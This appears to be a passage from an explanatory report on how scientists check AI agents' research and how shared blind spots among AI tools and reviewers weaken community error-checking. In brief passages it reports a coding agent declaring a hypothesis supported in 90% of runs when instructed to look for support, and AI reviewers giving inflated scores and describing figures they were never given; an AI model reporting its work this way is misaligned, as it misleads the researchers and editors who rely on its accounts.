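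### Repairing a run or repeating it

With the operator's approval, Óptima started a new search from the 18 valid measurements. The robot can take about one measurement a minute, so repeating all 18 might have taken only about 20 minutes. In another Óptima project, on a light-driven reaction, results arrived about once an hour, so repeating 18 of them would have taken about 18 hours. Finding out which results are still valid is more worthwhile when experiments are slower and more expensive.

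Repeating an agent's computer work is usually easy, but the scientist then has to understand the new run. Suh and colleagues interviewed users who estimated how long this takes. One user, whose runs lasted 5 to 30 minutes, spent between half an hour and an hour making sense of each, at least as long as the run itself. Two others, whose runs could last more than 19 hours, needed two hours or more. These estimates come from a few heavy users and cover only understanding the run, which is the first step in repairing it.

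Suppose an agent works for eight hours overnight, and a scientist spends two hours the next morning understanding what it did and finds a mistake. If she tells the agent to start again, the rerun takes none of her time, but the agent may make different choices, and she may need another two hours to understand them. If she instead corrects one line of the old code and runs it again, everything else stays the same and she has to check only what changed. Óptima's design makes this easier, because the agent writes an ordinary program to carry out the repeated steps and intervenes only when something needs interpreting.

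Correcting one line works only if she finds the right line. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) points out that an early error can compound through the later steps that depend on it. The runs it studied averaged 10 steps on scientific tasks and 33 on one set of computing tasks, and some reached 200. AI tools do not yet help much in finding the step where a run went wrong. In tests reported in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the best method identified the critical step 34% of the time on average, even with the information that each run had failed.

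The scientist could also do the work herself, which would give her a complete working picture. This would take months for a calculation like Schwartz's, but a short script might take only an afternoon, which could be less time than she would need to understand the agent's version.

Nobody appears to have compared how long scientists take to repair a faulty agent run with how long they take to repeat the work. An experiment could also separate the two parts of Bainbridge's premise, time pressure and not having followed the process. It would give the same faulty run to scientists who had followed it and scientists who had not, some with a deadline and some without. If both groups did equally well without a deadline, the difficulty of taking over would be due entirely to time pressure.

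### A map of the agent's decisions

Suh and colleagues built a tool, also called Atlas, to help researchers reconstruct a finished run. It draws the run as a tree, with the research question at the root and a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded for ruling any out. The researcher can trace any paper, hypothesis or finding back to the decision that produced it.

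In a test of Atlas, 14 researchers each supplied two research questions. An agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. The researchers then had about 20 minutes to review each run, one with Atlas and the other with an ordinary chat window and document viewer. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Thirteen of the 14 found the work less demanding with Atlas.

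The ordinary version contained the same record of rejected and postponed directions, but participants had trouble finding them in the long text. A complete log may therefore help a scientist little more than an incomplete one if she cannot see which entries matter. In a smaller test of a different tool, *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. Compared with an existing dashboard, the tool saved them 74 seconds per question about the files the agent had produced and 59 seconds per question about how the agent had spent its time.

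Neither result shows that people repair runs better. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what participants felt, not how accurately they checked the work. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied felt confident about code that was wrong. The tree may also repeat a mistaken reason the agent recorded. But it helped one researcher who used Atlas for about a week after the study. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset.

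Another participant wanted the agent to stop at checkpoints before important decisions. This would let the participant build up a working picture during the run, much as the manual operators did before their shift. But an agent that reached a checkpoint at midnight would have to wait until morning, and the researcher would lose some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

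## Checking by a research community

If control-room operators misinterpret an alarm, there may be nobody else to correct them in time, whereas other scientists can check a published claim for years. Reviewers may catch a mistake before publication, and rivals and people who repeat or build on the work may catch it later. Bainbridge's five premises describe what happens to an operator, so none of them covers checking by a community. Even if a scientist is inattentive, out of practice and unable to follow her AI tool, her field might still reject her wrong result.

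### Organised scepticism

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists follow. One of them, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined the evidence and logic behind it. The scepticism is organised because scientific institutions expect it of everyone, so it does not depend on each scientist doubting her own work. Schwartz had to look for faults in a paper he wanted to publish, whereas a rival can build a reputation by finding them.

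One person's lapse matters less when other people check the work on different days, with different methods and for different reasons. A rival may catch an error a year after a tired reviewer missed it. Outside chemists, for example, rejected the A-Lab team's claim of novelty.

Da Silva and colleagues add that science depends on trust in other scientists' integrity and expertise. Scientists don't have time to repeat every experiment they cite, so they examine a few claims closely and accept most others on trust. If authors get worse at checking their own work, their readers may still trust them as much as before.

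Extra checkers also don't help much if they all think alike. After the Michigan pipeline ruptured, the controllers called in their supervisors, who agreed with the controllers' wrong explanation of the alarms.

### Three checkers with a shared blind spot

To see how much independence between checkers helps, suppose a field's papers contain 1,000 errors and three people check every paper, each missing 40% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the errors, so 64 get through.

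Now suppose 200 of the errors lie in a blind spot that all three checkers share, and each checker independently misses 25% of the other 800. Each still misses 400 errors in total, so testing one checker alone would give the same result as before. But all three miss the 200 errors in the blind spot plus 800 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 12.5, of the others. About 21% of the errors get through, more than three times as many as when the checkers were independent.

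| Number of checkers | Errors they all miss if independent | Errors they all miss with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 160 | 250 |
| 3 | 64 | 213 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 |

The field cannot get the number of missed errors below 200 by adding more checkers like these. A fourth checker who missed 40% of errors, for reasons unrelated to why the others miss them, would cut the number from 213 to 85. Even if she missed 70%, a much worse rate than the others', only 149 errors would get through.

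A blind spot shared across a field is hard to detect. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Scientists could estimate the number of errors from two checkers' lists in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each checker finds 600. If the checkers find errors independently, 360 are on both lists and the estimate is 600 × 600 ÷ 360, or 1,000, which is correct. If neither checker can see 200 of the errors but they find the rest independently, 450 are on both lists and the estimate is 600 × 600 ÷ 450, or 800, which leaves out the 200 they couldn't see.

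### Messeri and Crockett on monocultures

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools could make whole fields more prone to error by making scientists work and think alike. The paper compares such a field to a monoculture, a crop of a single species, which is efficient to grow but easy for one disease to destroy.

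Messeri and Crockett (2024) sort the uses that scientists have proposed for AI into four roles. An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a Surrogate supplies artificial data or stands in for human participants, a Quant analyses data, and an Arbiter reviews papers. If the same few models filled all four roles, the Arbiter might share the blind spots of the tools that produced the work.

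Messeri and Crockett describe a monoculture of knowing, in which scientists favour questions and methods that suit AI tools, mainly quantitative ones aimed at prediction. They also describe a monoculture of knowers, in which the tools replace people who would have noticed different things because of their different backgrounds and training. Developers building a tool make dozens or even hundreds of judgements, such as what to include in its training data. A laboratory that adopts the tool also adopts these judgements, usually without seeing them. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett warns that an error in a model used in many fields could have widespread effects.

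Messeri and Crockett think scientists may not notice this narrowing because they are prone to illusions of understanding, believing they understand more than they do. A scientist with an illusion of explanatory depth mistakes a tool's accurate predictions for her own understanding of why something happens. With an illusion of exploratory breadth, she thinks she is considering every testable hypothesis, but she is considering only those that AI tools can test. With an illusion of objectivity, she thinks the tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its developers and training data. This last illusion is especially harmful to checking because someone who believes a tool is neutral has little reason to seek a different kind of checker.

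Messeri and Crockett say monocultures could develop even if every user were competent, because AI-assisted research is more productive and could crowd out other kinds. But their article is a perspective piece that draws on earlier studies of trust and diversity. It does not measure whether fields that use AI make more shared errors.

Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that companies keep their training data secret and change their models without disclosing it. Someone who repeats a study two years later may therefore be unable to use the same tool or find out how it has changed. Crockett recommends open-source models, tools built for specific tasks, and continued funding for qualitative research.

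### Evidence on shared errors

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two collections of test questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so replacing weak AI checkers with better ones may make the remaining mistakes more alike.

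A vote among models may not help. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

AI tools seem to differ more when finding errors in a paper than when choosing among given answers. In Litvak's test, the tools together caught many more of the planted errors than the best one did alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. Reviewers who mention the same faults don't necessarily miss the same ones,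 since two good reviewers may both point out a paper's worst fault. But the low human figure suggests that a second person usually adds something the first did not mention.

AI agents can also vary their methods more than the monoculture argument implies. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each do the analysis 20 times from scratch. Codex's methods were as varied as those of 20 of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Most of both agents' estimates were close to the human ones.

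However, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on one measure, a scale combining several questions about social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams chose questions based on their theories. Two AI checkers would therefore have tended to confirm each other's choice, whether or not it was better. The agents could also search the web, where the human teams' work was already public, so some of the variety in the agents' work may have come from people.

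Agreement between agents can also come from their instructions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed essentially the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Anyone who read only the conclusions might have thought that 18 of 20 separate analyses had confirmed it.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tests the monoculture argument in a simulation. Simulated scientists search for the best combination of yes-or-no decisions about a research project. The value of one decision may depend on others, so improving one can make another worse. In each round, a scientist may copy a more successful colleague, change a decision within her own specialty, or ask an AI tool.

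In the simulation, a tool that gave everyone the same advice helped only if the problem divided easily into separate parts and scientists used the tool moderately. Otherwise, they settled on similar approaches too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each scientist's situation helped under a wider range of conditions. Because the simulation models finding good approaches rather than catching errors, it is relevant to Messeri and Crockett's claim that monocultures make science less innovative, but not to their claim that monocultures make it more vulnerable to error.

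For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that do not reason before answering produced similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting, which people do more freely. This could weaken checking, because someone has to consider that an effect may not exist before trying to show that it doesn't. The study also analyzed 39 million papers and found that null claims became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

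People shared blind spots long before AI. Messeri and Crockett say that scientists once had such similar backgrounds that they mistook their common outlook for objectivity. Whether AI makes the problem worse depends partly on how reviewers use it. An AI reviewer that misses different errors from people could act like the fourth checker in the example. But if all three human reviewers consulted the same AI model before forming their own opinions, they might miss the same errors it did.

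### Too few reviewers

Some reviewers already seem to leave the whole job to AI. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Pangram Labs flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. If the flagged reviews were spread at random among papers with three reviewers each, about one paper in nine would have had at least two. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

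Workload is a likely reason. Submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, grew 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, and Emami and colleagues report that the number of reviewers did not keep pace. A third conference, AAAI, had AI review all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026, in addition to the usual human reviews. The medical journal *NEJM AI* is also trying out AI reviewers. AI conferences have grown unusually fast, so other fields may be under less strain, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a general shortage of qualified reviewers as scientific output rises at a historic rate.

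Reviewers miss even errors that are easy to check. Emami and colleagues cite a review that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS for 2025. Harder errors also get through. *FLAWS* (2025) notes that expert reviewers in controlled studies have recommended papers with major errors.

AI tools increase the number of papers that need review. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others. If every paper needs three reviews, a scientist who writes one paper a year has to do three reviews to balance the work she creates for others, and one who writes three papers has to do nine.

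Reviewers in a hurry can also no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work. The same article cites a study of more than two million preprints in which complex writing was once associated with a better chance of publication, but among papers written with AI it was associated with a worse chance.

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage if they were reliable, but *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that the models it tested failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores, and described figures they had not been given. An editor who read such a review might think someone had examined the figures.

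### Checks after publication

Repeating a study may reveal errors that reviewers missed, but scientists have little to gain from doing it. Universities judge scientists by papers, grants and citations, and repeating an experiment can take as long as the original while bringing less credit. Aiken (2026) writes that "publish or perish" incentives are also among the pressures on scientists to use AI.

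AI could make some replications much less work. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 numbers from an earlier paper on immigration and social policy. With the original code, the agents matched the paper except for one apparent misprint. With only a description of the methods, they almost never got exactly the same numbers, but Claude Code's results matched the paper's in direction and statistical significance 69% of the time, and Codex's did 78% of the time. The numbers differed partly because neither the paper nor its supplement described four of the choices its authors had made in preparing the data. Replicating a paper from its description can therefore expose gaps in its account of its methods, but rerunning the original code will repeat any mistakes in that code.

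New experiments can also be quick if they take place online. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system that designs psychology experiments, recruits participants and analyses their answers. Collecting the data took between 25 and 48 minutes per experiment. The researchers ran the whole process three times to study why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. The winning theories made similar predictions, but those from two of the runs explained people's judgements by comparison with a mental prototype, and the one from the third by a kind of statistical reasoning. The researchers would not have known that the explanation varied between runs if they had run the process only once.

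Physical experiments are harder to speed up. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect ideas to become almost free while laboratory tests and clinical trials remain expensive. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years. A laboratory that can afford only a few experiments will probably prefer testing its own new ideas to repeating someone else's experiments.

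Errors can also do harm for years before anyone finds them. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with very high public debt have much lower growth, and politicians cited this to argue for spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student who had to replicate a paper for a course, obtained their spreadsheet and found that it left five countries out of an average. He and two of his professors also disputed other choices in the analysis. Organised scepticism worked in this case, but it took three years and required someone with the original file, the skill to understand it and a reason to look.

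Herndon chose a famous paper. A paper that nobody uses may never get such a check, because scientists often find errors in a result only when they try to build on it and something fails. The study that Persuasion describes found that researchers engaged with one another's work 22% less with AI adoption. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that even real discoveries could get lost if AI generates more output than institutions can handle. An error in an unused paper does little harm at first, but an AI tool that searches the literature could later pass it on to someone who doesn't know that nobody checked it.

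### How many skilled checkers a field needs

Community checking gives each scientist a reason to worry less about her own skills. If she can no longer analyse a dataset by hand, one of her reviewers probably can. But her reviewers can reason the same way, and Prystawski and colleagues warn that deskilling could shrink the group of people qualified to judge what automated systems produce. A field can survive some of its members losing a skill, but not all of them. Checking protects the field from individual lapses but makes it easier for everyone to lose the skill at once, which is the collective form of Bainbridge's irony.

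Nobody appears to have estimated how many skilled checkers a field needs. A simple calculation suggests that the number depends on how many people read each result closely. If three randomly chosen scientists read a paper, 63% of the field must have the relevant skill to give a 95% chance that at least one reader has it. With 50 readers, the figure falls to 6%. A field that was losing its experts might therefore still catch errors in its famous papers, and so appear healthy, while missing errors in ordinary ones.

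Editors can improve checking by choosing reviewers for their skill, but skilled reviewers may not have enough time to check every paper. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, each needs one skilled reviewer, and a skilled reviewer can properly check ten a year. The field then needs 1,000 skilled reviewers. If AI tools triple the number of papers, it needs 3,000, unless the tools also do some of the checking. Editors also have to identify skilled reviewers, which is harder if a publication record no longer shows whether a scientist or her AI agent did the work.

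Both figures are probably too low. A skilled reader can still miss an error, and skilled readers who trained in the same few laboratories may miss the same ones. The field also needs some of them to spend time training their successors.

A scientific society could begin to replace these invented numbers with real ones by sending a paper with planted errors to a random sample of its members and asking them to check it without AI. The share of members who found each error would show how common the skill was. Because the society had planted the errors, it could also count the ones that everybody missed.
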